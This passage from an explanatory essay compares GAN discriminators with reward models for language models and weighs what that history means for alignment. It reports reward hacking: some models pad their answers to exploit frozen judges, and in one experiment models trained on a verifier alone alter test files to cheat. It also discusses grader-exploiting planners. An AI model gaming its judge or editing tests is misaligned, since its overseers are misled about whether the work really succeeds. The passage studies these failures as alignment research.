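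Tamber and colleagues also trained a language model with 8 billion parameters against each kind of reward model. The model trained against the hardened judge stayed closer to the original. Another language model compared the two models' responses to 1,774 prompts. It preferred those from the model trained against the hardened judge 46.3% of the time and those from the other model 42.6% of the time, with the rest tied. Under a stronger KL penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. Both differences are statistically significant but small. The model that compared the responses is also a learned judge, although neither model had trained against it.

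The most heavily hardened reward model was slightly worse than the ordinary one at predicting preferences on undamaged text, but the language model trained against it was still preferable to the one trained against the ordinary reward model. Accuracy on a fixed test set therefore doesn't fully predict how well a judge will withstand optimisation.

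## Judges trained alongside language models

Gao and colleagues predicted that retraining a reward model during optimisation would remove part of its error. Since late 2025, several groups have gone further and trained the judge and the language model together, as in a GAN. Some also ran the same training with the judge frozen, so their results directly show the effect of updating the judge.

### Turning the judge's score into a reward

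Language models write text as a series of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. As in the text GANs of 2017 to 2020, gradients can't pass back through the choice of tokens, so the judge's score serves as a reward for policy-gradient training. Most of the new work uses GRPO, a version in which the update for each answer depends on its advantage over a group of answers to the same prompt:

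advantage of an answer = (its score − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation

GRPO uses only the relative differences between scores within a group. Scores of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 give the same advantages as scores of 1, 2 and 3. A judge that recognises every answer as generated can therefore still guide the model, provided it ranks the answers sensibly. Under the original GAN loss, an image generator gets almost no gradient from such a judge. But when the scores in a group differ only by noise, GRPO magnifies the noise by dividing by their standard deviation.

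The generator now also starts as a pretrained language model that already writes fluently. The judge usually starts as a copy of a similar model, with an added layer that turns its internal features into a score. Those features already carry information about an answer's meaning before the judge is trained to score it.

Gradients cannot pass through discrete text, so Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization*, train discriminators on a language model's internal features instead. But their method learns from a fixed set of answers, and the discriminators only keep the model's features close to those of a reference model.

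### Generative adversarial distillation

The clearest test is Microsoft's *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), in which Ye, Dong and colleagues trained small open models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model whose answers they could collect but whose word probabilities they could not see. The students had 3 to 14 billion parameters and were trained on about 200,000 prompts with the teacher's answers. A discriminator learned to score the teacher's answer to each prompt above the student's, using the same paired loss as R3GAN. Developers usually train reward models on human preferences with this loss too, so the discriminator amounts to a reward model trained to always prefer the teacher's answer.

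Training has two stages.

1. In the warm-up, which takes one pass through the data, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers by maximum likelihood. The discriminator trains on the same prompts with the paired loss.
2. In the adversarial stage, which takes two more passes, the student writes eight answers to each prompt and the discriminator scores them. GRPO updates the student, and then the discriminator gets an update on the same answers, each paired with the teacher's.

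To test the value of updating the judge, Ye and colleagues also trained a student against a frozen one. They gave this student the same warm-up, froze it, trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes, and then froze the discriminator and resumed training the student. After about 300 steps the student was exploiting the judge with very long answers, up to 1,300 tokens. The teacher's answers to the test prompts averaged 329. With an updated discriminator, Ye and colleagues saw no such behaviour over what they describe as thousands of steps. (The standard schedule has about 2,400, and the warm-up takes a third of them.)

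The student trained with the updated judge became wordier. The 14-billion-parameter student's average answer grew from 322 tokens to 439 after training, while ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers left the average at 319. For each model, Ye and colleagues also reported the saved version that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored highest among those whose answers had an acceptable length. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the "level of detail". The experiment is good evidence that updating the judge prevents runaway length, but it doesn't rule out a slower drift toward longer answers.

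GPT-4o rated each answer against one of its own, on a scale where 50 means equal quality. On the main test set, adversarial training beat fine-tuning by 0.5 to 1.6 points for the five students. The largest student scored 52.1, slightly above its teacher's 51.7. Human raters compared three of the adversarially trained students with their fine-tuned and original versions. They preferred the adversarially trained model more than half the time in almost every comparison, and preferred the other model less than 30% of the time.

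The method still needed the student and the discriminator to be well matched. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with the full method but 49.0 without the discriminator's warm-up, slightly below the 49.2 it got from fine-tuning alone. Replacing the paired loss with the classic one lowered the smallest student's score by a point. Giving that student a discriminator more than twice its size also lowered its score by about a point, although a larger discriminator had helped the image GANs of Hyun and colleagues.

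### More tests with frozen and updated judges

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a similar comparison with a judge simple enough to inspect. The judge used only the length and topics of an answer to tell experts' demonstrations from the model's answers. In one frozen judge, length contributed

2.57 · ℓ + 2.75 · ℓ²

to the score, where ℓ is the number of tokens divided by 2,048. An answer of 1,024 tokens gets about 2.0 from this term and one of 2,048 tokens gets 5.3, so the model could always raise its score by writing more.

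It did so on both sets of demonstrations in the study, labelled adult and child. By the end, the frozen judges ranked an expert's answer above the model's in only 9% and 6% of pairs. A measure of how far the model's answer lengths differed from the experts' was 0.46 and 0.48, compared with 0.09 and 0.07 when the judges kept learning. These runs started from a model fine-tuned on demonstrations. When training started from a general instruction-tuned model instead, the frozen judges did no such damage, and the length differences were only 0.05 and 0.03. The paper limits its claim to the failure seen in these runs.

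*Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case. These language models generate text through a continuous process, so training can pass the slope of the judge's score directly back to the generator. The task was Game24, a puzzle about combining numbers to make 24, and the judge estimated whether an attempt would succeed. With a frozen judge, training helped at first, but then the judge's average score climbed from about 3 to over 80 while the true success rate fell from 78% to 0%. A better-trained frozen judge didn't prevent this, but refitting the judge after every update kept its scores in a sensible range. Each refit could use the true outcomes of new attempts, which are better information than a discriminator gets.

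### Keeping old answers in the judge's training

A judge that is updated during training can lose its ability to detect mistakes it used to catch. Meta researchers identified this weakness in Microsoft's method in September 2026. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method's discriminator trains only on the student's latest answers. If the student briefly stops making some kind of mistake, the discriminator stops training on examples of it, although the student could make it again.

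Ma and colleagues therefore keep a pool of the 4,096 most recent comparisons between teacher and student, which covers only about the last 16 steps. Half of each discriminator batch comes from this pool and half from new answers, so the total amount of discriminator training stays the same. The student still trains only on its new answers.

They also calculate what the ideal discriminator's score would be. Apart from a constant for each prompt, it is

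log(teacher's probability of the answer / its probability among the student's answers in the batch)

Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the student does the reverse. The ideal score for A is then log 16, or 2.77, higher than the score for B. If the pool contains A and B equally often, mixing it equally with the student's answers gives 35% A and 65% B, and the gap shrinks to 2.01. The judge still scores A higher, but its scores change less when the student's answers shift temporarily.

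The formula also shows that the judge's score can't measure absolute quality. When the student matches the teacher exactly, the ratio is 1 for every answer, so all answers get the same score. *GLARE* (2026), which uses a co-trained judge to forecast social dynamics, warns that such a score is not a "calibrated, policy-independent measure of response quality". Researchers therefore need another way to track progress and decide when to stop training.

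Ma and colleagues used three language models to rate the answers on the same scale as before. The table gives the average over four test sets for a student with 7 billion parameters.

| Rating model | Original student | Fine-tuning | Microsoft's method | With old answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.5 | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.4 | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |

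For this student, Microsoft's method beat fine-tuning by 0.1 to 1.9 points, depending on which model did the rating. Keeping old answers added 1.0 to 2.0 points for this student and one from another model family. It helped in all 24 combinations of student, rating model and test set, but these share prompts and reference answers, so they aren't independent tests. Ma and colleagues trained each method from three random starts.

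In one run of 748 adversarial updates, Ma and colleagues measured how often the discriminator ranked the teacher's answer above the student's new one. Under Microsoft's method, the average was 89%, so the student was still far from matching the teacher. But the figure fell below 50% six times, meaning the discriminator briefly preferred the student's answers. Keeping old answers reduced these lapses to one. The frozen length judges ended up preferring the student's answers permanently.

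### Multiplying the judge by a verifier

A discriminator can also supplement a reward that is useful but incomplete. A program can check whether corrected code passes its tests, for example, but not whether the correction is one that another programmer would want to read. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combined the two kinds of judgement in a method called VARL. Its reward is

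reward = pass × D(features of the output)

where pass is 1 if the output satisfies the verifier and 0 otherwise, and D is the discriminator's probability that a human wrote it. An output that fails the verifier earns nothing however human it looks.

The MIT group tried VARL on three tasks, with models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

| Task | What passes | Result with VARL | Result with the verifier alone |
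|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | Code that passes its tests | Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, with edits about as small as people's | Similar accuracy, but the model rewrote whole programs |
| Writing stories | A story that a language model prefers to a human's | Win rate rose from 2% to 22% | Slightly higher win rate, but over half the stories had an ominous tone |
| Arithmetic puzzles with editable tests | Code that passes the tests the model hands in | True accuracy rose from 20% to 60% | The model learned to alter the tests |

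About 10% of the human stories had an ominous tone. The "verifier" for stories was a frozen learned judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so this experiment tests whether a co-trained judge can limit the exploitation of a frozen one. It apparently can, with a slightly lower win rate, although the final win rates came from another language model, GPT-5.5.

In the arithmetic task, a model could pass by solving the puzzle or by changing the test file. Models trained on the verifier alone cheated more than 96% of the time, even with a KL penalty. Models trained with VARL cheated about 1% of the time. Their cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell, probably because the discriminator learned to recognise it.

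The demonstrations came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and 10% of them contained the same cheat. If half of the trained model's passing answers are cheats, an ideal discriminator scores a cheat at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 and an honest answer at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64, which pushes the model back toward honest answers. A frozen discriminator would keep whatever scores it had learned before cheating became common. The same formula gives cheats and honest answers equal scores once cheating falls to 10%, the rate in the demonstrations, so it doesn't explain why the actual rate fell to 1%.

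When Damani and colleagues added the two rewards on this task instead of multiplying them, a cheating answer kept its full credit from the verifier even if the discriminator detected it, and the results were much worse. In bug fixing, adding worked about as well as multiplying.

They needed several measures to keep training stable:

- The discriminator receives only selected features of the output. For stories, these are short descriptions of plot, style and tone, which another language model writes.
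- The discriminator trains alone for the first 20 steps.
- Half of its generated examples come from recent outputs and half from a random sample of all earlier ones.
- It trains only on outputs that pass the verifier.
- It gets an update only when its accuracy on the latest outputs is below 80%.

When the discriminator was given whole stories, it relied heavily on their length. The length of the model's stories then swung widely during training, and their win rate suffered. The swings resemble the cycling in image GANs, and updating the judge didn't prevent them. Damani and colleagues say that engineering effort reduced the instability of adversarial training but didn't eliminate it.

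Models trained on the discriminator's score alone made small, human-looking corrections to code but fixed no more bugs than before. Their stories resembled human ones but won only slightly more often, and on the arithmetic task they seldom cheated but solved few additional puzzles. The models had learned the style of the demonstrations from the discriminator, but not how to be correct. The discriminator could have acted as a verifier if correctness had been easy to recognise, but differences in style were easier to learn.

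### Keeping a musical accompanist varied

A small but unusually well-tested example comes from music. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play chords under a live melody without access to the upcoming notes. The main reward came from frozen networks that scored how well the chords fitted the melody. The model exploited this reward by repeating a few simple chords that went with almost anything.

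Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that received only the chords and learned to tell the model's from those in real songs. The full reward was

fit with the melody + penalties for breaking set rules − log(1 − D(chords))

Wu and colleagues worried that the discriminator would get too far ahead of the model, so for the first 200 steps they updated it once for every five model updates. After that, they updated it only when the rewards it had recently given averaged above 1, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63 and meant that the model was beginning to fool it. The discriminator received only 67 updates in 1,000 steps. Yin and colleagues had found the opposite schedule necessary in image distillation, with five discriminator updates for each student update, because their discriminator had been lagging behind.

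| Training | Harmony | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| Chords from real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

Harmony is the share of time that the melody note belongs to the chord, and variety is an estimate of the number of distinct patterns in the chords. The discriminator restored most of the lost variety without reducing harmony. The result held across three random starts, on a dataset not used in training, and with a different reinforcement-learning method.

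Twelve experienced musicians then played with the system and rated it significantly higher than an earlier system, ReaLchords, for how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt they had. ReaLchords also differed in its training data and in one other term of its objective, so the ratings don't isolate the effect of the discriminator.

The model could still exploit a discriminator that was updated during training. When Wu and colleagues removed the rule penalties, the model learned to score well with chord sequences in an invalid format. Restoring only the penalty for invalid sequences fixed this. Doubling the weight of the discriminator's reward lowered harmony to 0.456, as the model followed the melody less closely.

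### Rewards for reasoning

VARL's discriminator couldn't teach correctness, but a judge trained on different examples can come closer to doing so. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained a judge on worked solutions to mathematical, medical and general science questions. If every expert solution counts as good and every model solution as bad, the judge mostly learns the experts' style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore also counted the model's solutions as good when they reached the same final answer as the expert. The bad examples were the model's other solutions and copies of expert solutions with errors inserted.

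In a test on school mathematics, this change raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 31% to 56%. The correlation between the judge's score and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47, and to 0.54 with the inserted errors. Comparing final answers with the expert's gives the judge much of the information that an answer key would, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as working without a verifier.

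The main comparison covered three models on three sets of questions. Training with the judge beat fine-tuning on the expert solutions in seven of the nine combinations. The next table gives accuracy on school mathematics, where the gains were largest.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Judge scores the end of the solution | Judge scores every token | Reward from an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% | 85.8% | 38.4% | 89.0% |
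| Llama3.1-8B | 66.6% | 80.6% | 64.6% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6% | 90.4% | 89.6% | 91.6% |

Scoring every token made training less stable, though it should give the model more precise feedback. In some runs the judge's reward rose while accuracy didn't, even though Fanconi and colleagues had warmed up the judge for 250 steps, updated it three times for each update to the model, and mixed in examples from the last 50 batches. A judge that learns alongside the model can therefore still stop measuring what it is supposed to measure. The researchers attribute the problem to the judge's mistakes on individual tokens, which add noise to the reward.

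A reward from the answer key did better than the learned judge in all nine combinations. When such a key exists, a co-trained judge may be more useful for preparing a model to train on the key. In *Beyond SFT-to-RL*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried this with models that answer questions about images. They fine-tuned each model on demonstrations, then trained it for a fixed number of steps against two discriminators, one for its description of the image and one for its reasoning. For the last stage of training, they replaced both discriminators with a program that checked answers. Training against the discriminators first raised final average accuracy by 4.4 points for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 6.0 points for one with 8 billion.

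### Anchors, scale and evaluation

The judges in the four main studies, and in the work on keeping old answers, learn from examples of the output the researchers want. Those examples stay the same as the generator improves, so they give the constantly changing judge a fixed reference.

| Study | Examples of the desired output | Generator | Steps of training against the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | GPT-5-Chat's answers | 3 to 14 billion parameters | About 1,600 |
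| Ma and colleagues | GPT-5-Chat's answers | 7 to 8 billion | 748 |
| Damani and colleagues | Human bug fixes and stories, o4-mini's solutions | 3 to 8 billion | Under 200 |
| Wu and colleagues | Chords from real songs | A small 8-layer network | 1,000 |
| Fanconi and colleagues | Solutions by people and language models | 4 to 8 billion | 400 |

Anchoring a judge to examples limits what a model can learn from it. A discriminator rewards resemblance to the examples, including their faults, and can't detect when an answer is better than all of them. VARL can improve on its examples only because its verifier measures success separately. Suitable examples may not exist for the harder aims of alignment.

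The runs are also short, at a few hundred steps. Gao and colleagues' over-optimisation curves show that a frozen judge can look reliable until the generator has moved far enough from its starting point, and an updated judge might fail in the same way, only later than these runs can show. BigGAN trained for 165,000 updates before it collapsed. An update to a language model isn't equivalent to one in a GAN trained from scratch, but none of these studies trains a judge alongside a generator for nearly that long, or uses a generator larger than 14 billion parameters.

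Other language models rated the distilled students and the stories, and they could share a bias toward length or polish with the judges used in training. The results for code and mathematics are more reliable because programs checked the answers, and so are the results from tests with human raters and musicians.

A judge can also be updated without examples to imitate. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing against a preference model. Periodically, a language model checked recent answers for bad habits that the preference model seemed to reward, and wrote penalties for them. Without the penalties, the preference model's score kept rising while results on outside tests eventually declined. Adding the penalties allowed longer training and improved the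 results. The penalties depend on the language model's judgement of what is a bad habit, so they can correct only the faults it detects.

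## What the history implies for aligning AI systems with learned evaluators

The history of GANs can support a pessimistic argument about alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend:

1. Researchers stopped using co-trained judges to train image generators.
2. They stopped because generators are hard to train against such judges.
3. They could stop because their goal was to match a distribution, and they had plenty of samples from it.
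4. People working on alignment often have no samples of the behaviour they want and must rely on an evaluator.
5. Alignment therefore inherits a problem that image generation avoided.

### How far image generation left the judge behind

Researchers no longer use a co-trained judge as the generator's main source of training signal. Discriminators are still common in autoencoders, distillation and post-training, but they are usually added once the generator is already good. JiT and W-Flow also show that a good image model can train without one.

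A language model first learns by maximum likelihood from a huge amount of text, and developers bring in a reward model only afterwards. Alignment therefore resembles adversarial post-training of a diffusion model more than it resembles the training of BigGAN, whose generator started from random weights. Late adversarial training often works, but it can still be fragile. Lin and colleagues saw it diverge when they halved the number of discriminator updates.

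Difficulty only partly explains why researchers left GANs. GigaGAN trained stably on billions of images in 2023, and the field still didn't return to them. One could reply that instability wasn't the only difficulty, and that extra tuning and mode dropping made co-trained judges more trouble than they were worth once an alternative existed. Before that, researchers put up with these problems for years, and people working on alignment might reasonably do the same where they have no alternative.

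Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, used GANs as a warning in an online discussion about long-term planning by AI systems. He had called their training issues "well understood", and explained that he meant researchers know the problem exists, not how to solve it. His concern was that when one model supervises another and both are learning, they can settle into a state where the supervisor gives high scores to outputs that people would consider bad.

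Barak's example was OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, whose quality fell when it was optimised too far against its reward model. A researcher who had measured over-optimisation with Gao replied that the reward model in their experiments learned only from the original model's outputs, while a discriminator constantly gets new data. The researcher also thought mode collapse in GANs was largely unrelated to over-optimisation. Later experiments support this distinction. Updating the judge stopped answers from growing uncontrollably long in Microsoft's distilled language models, but a GAN still dropped modes even though its judge was updated throughout and its training was stable.

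Gwern asked Barak for evidence that training at BigGAN's scale or above doesn't solve GANs' instability. GigaGAN provided some a few months later, when enlarging StyleGAN2 made it unstable despite the enormous dataset, although changes to the architecture then fixed this. Gwern and Barak also disagreed about whether scale alone would make judges hard to fool. Barak pointed out that training image classifiers on deliberately misleading examples had improved their resistance to attack far more than extra data had. Gwern thought much larger networks might still be enough, since most research on defences had used small ones.

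Barak's more general point applies to any learned judge, including a frozen one. A judge can score ordinary outputs accurately and still be badly wrong about the output it scores highest. Suppose there are a million possible answers, each with a true quality between 0 and 1. The judge scores all of them correctly except one worthless answer, which it scores 2. Its average error is only 0.000002. Picking an answer at random has a one-in-a-million chance of returning the worthless one, but picking the highest-scoring answer always returns it.

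Barak concludes that developers should give AI systems concrete, measurable goals rather than rely on two learners reaching a good equilibrium. He would not, for example, set a program that writes code against one that is rewarded for every bug it finds. This advice is sensible when someone can write down the goal and measure it, but those are the easier cases for alignment.

### What the samples made possible

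The move from GANs to diffusion models required both sample images and a loss that could turn each image into many small problems with known answers. Researchers already had plenty of images in 2014, so the images alone can't explain the move. But the argument only requires that samples were necessary, and they were, because a program can't compute the noise-prediction target without a clean image to add noise to.

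A stronger objection is that GANs also needed samples, since a discriminator can't learn without real images. Both GANs and diffusion models had examples of what they were meant to produce, so their history is an imperfect guide to the hardest cases in alignment, where nobody has such examples. A reward model trained on human comparisons can at least be built without examples of ideal behaviour, because people only have to say which of two flawed answers is better. Where good examples do exist, as they did for the student models that imitated GPT-5-Chat, developers can choose between maximum likelihood and a discriminator, much as image researchers could.

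Samples don't fully define the goal for images either, because people want pictures that look better and follow the prompt more closely than a typical picture in the training data. Developers first used guidance for this, and systems such as Qwen-Image-2.0 now add reinforcement learning against reward models. This supports the pessimistic argument, since developers no longer needed a learned judge to teach models what images look like but went back to using one when they wanted to teach models which images people prefer.

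### Imitation

The claim that alignment must rely on an evaluator seems too strong at first, because a model can learn from examples of honest advice and careful reasoning by maximum likelihood, with a fixed target and no judge. The text used to train language models already includes many such examples, and people can write more.

A model trained to imitate demonstrations is limited by what they contain. The researcher Ege Erdil argues that a model trained only to predict what a person would do could be much faster and cheaper than people, but wouldn't come up with plans that people wouldn't have thought of. It would also repeat people's mistakes. In the arithmetic task that Damani and colleagues used, 10% of the demonstrations cheated by changing the tests, so a perfect imitator would cheat 10% of the time.

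Developers can try to improve on imitation by selecting among imitated actions. A quantiliser draws actions from a model of human behaviour, scores them, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q. However wrong the scores are, no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the model. If people would take some harmful action once in a million cases and q is 1%, the quantiliser will take it at most once in 10,000.

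The limit also applies to good actions, so a quantiliser remains very unlikely to choose a brilliant plan that almost nobody would think of. Erdil adds that some dangerous actions may not be rare. For instance, a person might well try to build a powerful optimiser. A quantiliser also needs scores, which for most goals would have to come from a learned judge.

A commenter replied to Erdil that a planning system doesn't have to copy human actions. It could learn from simulated futures, as an image model learns from pictures, and so propose plans that no person had considered. But the simulations can't determine which futures are good, so this approach again needs an evaluator.

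### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains a language model on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The derivation starts from the usual objective, which is to raise the reward r while a KL penalty of weight β keeps the model π close to the original model π₀. The best possible π gives each answer y a probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β), and solving this for the reward gives

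r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant for the prompt

Suppose people prefer answer w to answer l with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The constant cancels, and fitting the comparisons by maximum likelihood means minimising

loss = −log σ(β · log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β · log(π(l)/π₀(l)))

This loss uses only the language model and a frozen copy of the original model. It has the same form as the paired loss in R3GAN, but with the language model's log-probability ratio in place of the discriminator's score.

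DPO removes the separate reward model, but the language model still contains a learned reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) found that DPO and similar methods deteriorate much as ordinary training on a reward model does. Quality fell as the model moved further from the original, often before training finished one pass through the data.

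For example, suppose the original model gives the preferred and rejected answers a probability of 0.3 each, and all other answers share the remaining 0.4. Training then lowers the preferred answer to 0.1 and the rejected one to 0.01. With β = 0.1, the loss improves from 0.693 to 0.585, although the preferred answer is only a third as likely as before. The other answers now have a total probability of 0.89, but the data contain no comparisons involving them and so no evidence about whether they are good.

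One remedy is to collect new comparisons of the model's current answers and train again. That can catch new faults, but people or another model must keep making the comparisons. Jiang and colleagues keep the comparisons fixed and use discriminators to hold the model near a reference model. Their method reintroduces judges trained alongside the model, although this kind of training was meant to be simpler because it had no separate judge.

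No version of DPO can correct a mistake people make consistently. If they prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the loss rewards the confident answer, just as a reward model trained on the same comparisons would.

### Verifiable rewards

Some goals need no learned judge because a program can check the result by running code against tests, comparing an answer with a key, or verifying a formal proof. Such a check is usually better than a learned judge. In experiments by Fanconi and colleagues, training on an answer key beat training on their learned judge in every combination of model and question set.

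However, a program checks only what its designers thought to specify. When trained on the verifier alone, Damani and colleagues' models learned to alter the tests. Erdil gives a subtler example in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which was trained only to win. When it is far ahead, it may play moves that look random, because almost any move still wins. The reward contained no error, but someone who wants to learn good moves from the program needs something the reward doesn't measure.

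Nobody has a program that can check whether advice is honest, a summary is fair or a long-term plan is safe. Developers can use code to check parts of these tasks, such as whether the quotations in a summary are accurate, and leave the rest to a learned judge. Damani and colleagues' method, VARL, used a discriminator to cover what the tests missed, but the discriminator needed demonstrations to learn from.

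Alignment therefore depends on a learned evaluator less often than the pessimistic argument implies. Imitation is enough when people can demonstrate what they want, and a program is better than a learned evaluator when it can check the whole goal. DPO needs people to compare outputs reliably. The argument is strongest for tasks that meet none of these conditions, such as judging long, complex work that exceeds its overseers' abilities. People who worry about very capable systems are also most concerned about these tasks.

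### How reward models differ from discriminators

Even on those tasks, using a learned evaluator need not bring back the problems of GANs. Most developers freeze their reward models, at least for a while, so their main problem is over-optimisation rather than cycling or collapse. But they have to manage one risk or the other, because the system being trained can exploit flaws in a frozen reward model, and updating the reward model changes the training target. Several differences between discriminators and reward models affect how hard these risks are to manage.

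| | Discriminator in a standard GAN | Reward model for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal end of training | Real and generated images get the same score | The generator earns the highest score the penalty allows |
| Source of new labels | Automatic | People, or a model standing in for them |
| Accuracy of the labels | Always correct | Sometimes wrong, possibly in a consistent direction |
| Examples of the desired output | Required | Not required, since comparisons are enough |
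| Generator's starting point | Random weights | A capable pretrained model |

The most basic difference is the goal. A GAN's generator has nothing left to gain once it matches the data. A reward model still ranks some answers above others even when all are good, so training can always push the model toward a higher score. A KL penalty creates a stopping point, at a distribution proportional to π₀ · e^(r/β), but the reward's errors are still in the exponent. With β = 0.5, an answer overrated by 2 points becomes e⁴ (about 55) times too common relative to correctly scored answers.

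The need for human labels is another reason to expect more trouble in alignment. The program that trains a GAN generates the fake images itself, so it can label millions of them correctly using only computation. Lin and colleagues could therefore give their discriminator 16 updates for every generator update. New human judgements take time and money. Raters can also share a bias, which collecting more judgements doesn't correct.

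Training new judges on examples of good answers, as Microsoft did with answers from GPT-5-Chat, makes labeling automatic again, because each new answer from the student is labeled worse than the teacher's. But these labels are correct only while the teacher's answer is better, which may change as the student improves.

Discriminators and reward models may also differ in how well they need to generalise, though this is less certain. A discriminator only has to guide a generator that trains alongside it, while a reward model has to score answers unlike any that people have labelled. BigGAN's discriminator recognised nearly all its training images as real but only about half of new real ones, and the generator still learned well. A reward model that did so much worse on new answers would be of little use. One contribution to *GAN Discriminators Don’t Generalize?*, an online discussion of this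 result, suggests that the discriminator did learn something general, because one that had only memorised its training images should have rejected almost every new real image.

Other differences favour alignment. A pretrained language model already writes well, so the reward has to change it much less than a discriminator has to change a generator that starts from noise. The KL penalty helps keep the model close to where it started, and developers can stop training early if its results on outside tests decline. A frozen reward model also stays useful for longer than a frozen discriminator.

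### The argument about generated faces

People have cited image generators as evidence about alignment since at least 2022. One worry about powerful AI is that human values are fragile, meaning that a system that learned them with one important part missing might produce a worthless future. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) replies that human faces are fragile too, since a face without a nose doesn't look normal, yet image generators learn from examples to produce faces with noses. If machine learning can capture one complicated concept this well, it might also learn human values well enough.

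Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered, "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human". A generator produces typical faces, but an AI system pursuing a goal would look for whatever scored highest on its measure of that goal. His objection is that producing typical examples doesn't show that the highest-scoring example would be acceptable.

The "maximally face-like" image could be the one a generator is most likely to produce or the one a discriminator scores highest. The same distinction applies to essays. The most probable essay is a single word, or the same word repeated if one corrects for length, but someone who wants a very good essay is looking for quality rather than probability. The discriminator's score is the closer analogy to quality, and it is also where a learned judge's errors matter most.

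Erdil and Ronny Fernandez discussed Grace's argument in a recorded conversation. Fernandez found the comparison with faces persuasive at first. Erdil accepted that machine learning can learn complicated functions, but doubted that people could safely connect such a function to a powerful optimiser. He called GAN training "famously unstable". If the discriminator is held fixed while the generator trains, he said, the generator eventually learns to exploit a defect in it and produces images that look obviously wrong to people.

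Experiments support him on this point, both in the image GANs of Farnia and Ozdaglar and in Microsoft's distilled language models.

A commenter objected that nobody has a good reason to hold the discriminator fixed, and that diffusion models don't have this problem. A diffusion model has one objective and no discriminator, so making it larger or training it for longer produces more realistic images. Erdil replied that people avoid holding the discriminator fixed because they know it would fail, which was the point of his example.

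The commenter is right about the basic diffusion loss, but less so about alignment. Developers do keep reward models fixed, because new human judgements are expensive. A diffusion model avoids exploiting a judge because it samples from a distribution instead of searching for a maximum. The problem can return when someone asks it for an especially good output. The commenter conceded that giving a discriminator too much weight during sampling produces bizarre images, but blamed a badly chosen setting. That is fair for images, where anyone can see that the setting is wrong, but when a reward model judges difficult work, the developer may see only a rising score.

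The commenter also suggested improving the judge together with the generator whenever outputs become unfamiliar. This proposed fix for the problem of a fixed judge relies on co-training, which diffusion was supposed to have made unnecessary. Recent experiments with language models make the proposal more plausible than it was in 2022, but the judges in those experiments learned from fixed examples of good outputs.

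In a related exchange, another participant argued that staying close to the training distribution protects quality only by sacrificing unusual outputs. He predicted that a diffusion model trained on every kind of image except faces, then steered towards faces with a classifier, would produce poor or nightmarish results. Nobody in the exchange tested this. If he is right, the safety of guided sampling depends on the training data already containing something close to the goal, and guided sampling would be much less useful for producing new solutions.

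Fernandez came to think that the main weakness in the comparison was the human evaluator. People recognise faces almost perfectly, so any mistake by the generator is obvious. They are much less reliable at recognising a good plan or a good state of the world. A model trained on their judgements might learn to produce plans that look good to them, including some that are awful. The same problem affects the labels used to train any reward model, whether or not developers keep updating it.

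Erdil put more weight on how much harm each mistake does, drawing on the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between low-stakes and high-stakes settings. An image generator can produce an ugly face without doing any harm, and its developers can then correct the generator. When one bad decision could be catastrophic, developers may not get the chance to correct the system. At an error rate of one in a million, a system that makes ten million independent decisions will make about ten errors on average, and the chance that it makes none is about 1 in 22,000.

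Fernandez replied that even so, such a system would be far better than one that always aimed at a terrible outcome. Both points are reasonable because they address different questions. Good image models are evidence that training can make a system behave well nearly always, which was the part of the fragility argument that Grace disputed. But people have only tested these models where errors do little harm, so their success isn't evidence that the remaining errors would be tolerable.

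### Agents that try to satisfy a grader

The commenter on Erdil's conversation noticed that image classifiers had become superhuman long before generators could produce realistic images, which suggested that judging plans might also be easier than making them. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, denies that this helps when the planner searches for plans that will get a high grade. A planner with information about how the grader works can propose plans that exploit the grader's weaknesses, and these could be much harder to judge than plans made without that aim.

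Turner considers an AI system with two parts, an actor that proposes plans and a grader that evaluates them. He compares two children. One wants to work hard and behave well, while the other wants to do whatever his mother would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. They act alike while they are young. As the second child gets cleverer, he discovers what else affects his mother's evaluations, such as her crush on his gym teacher, and starts to exploit it. In the extreme case, he searches for anything that would make her give him an enormous score, including things that have nothing to do with school.

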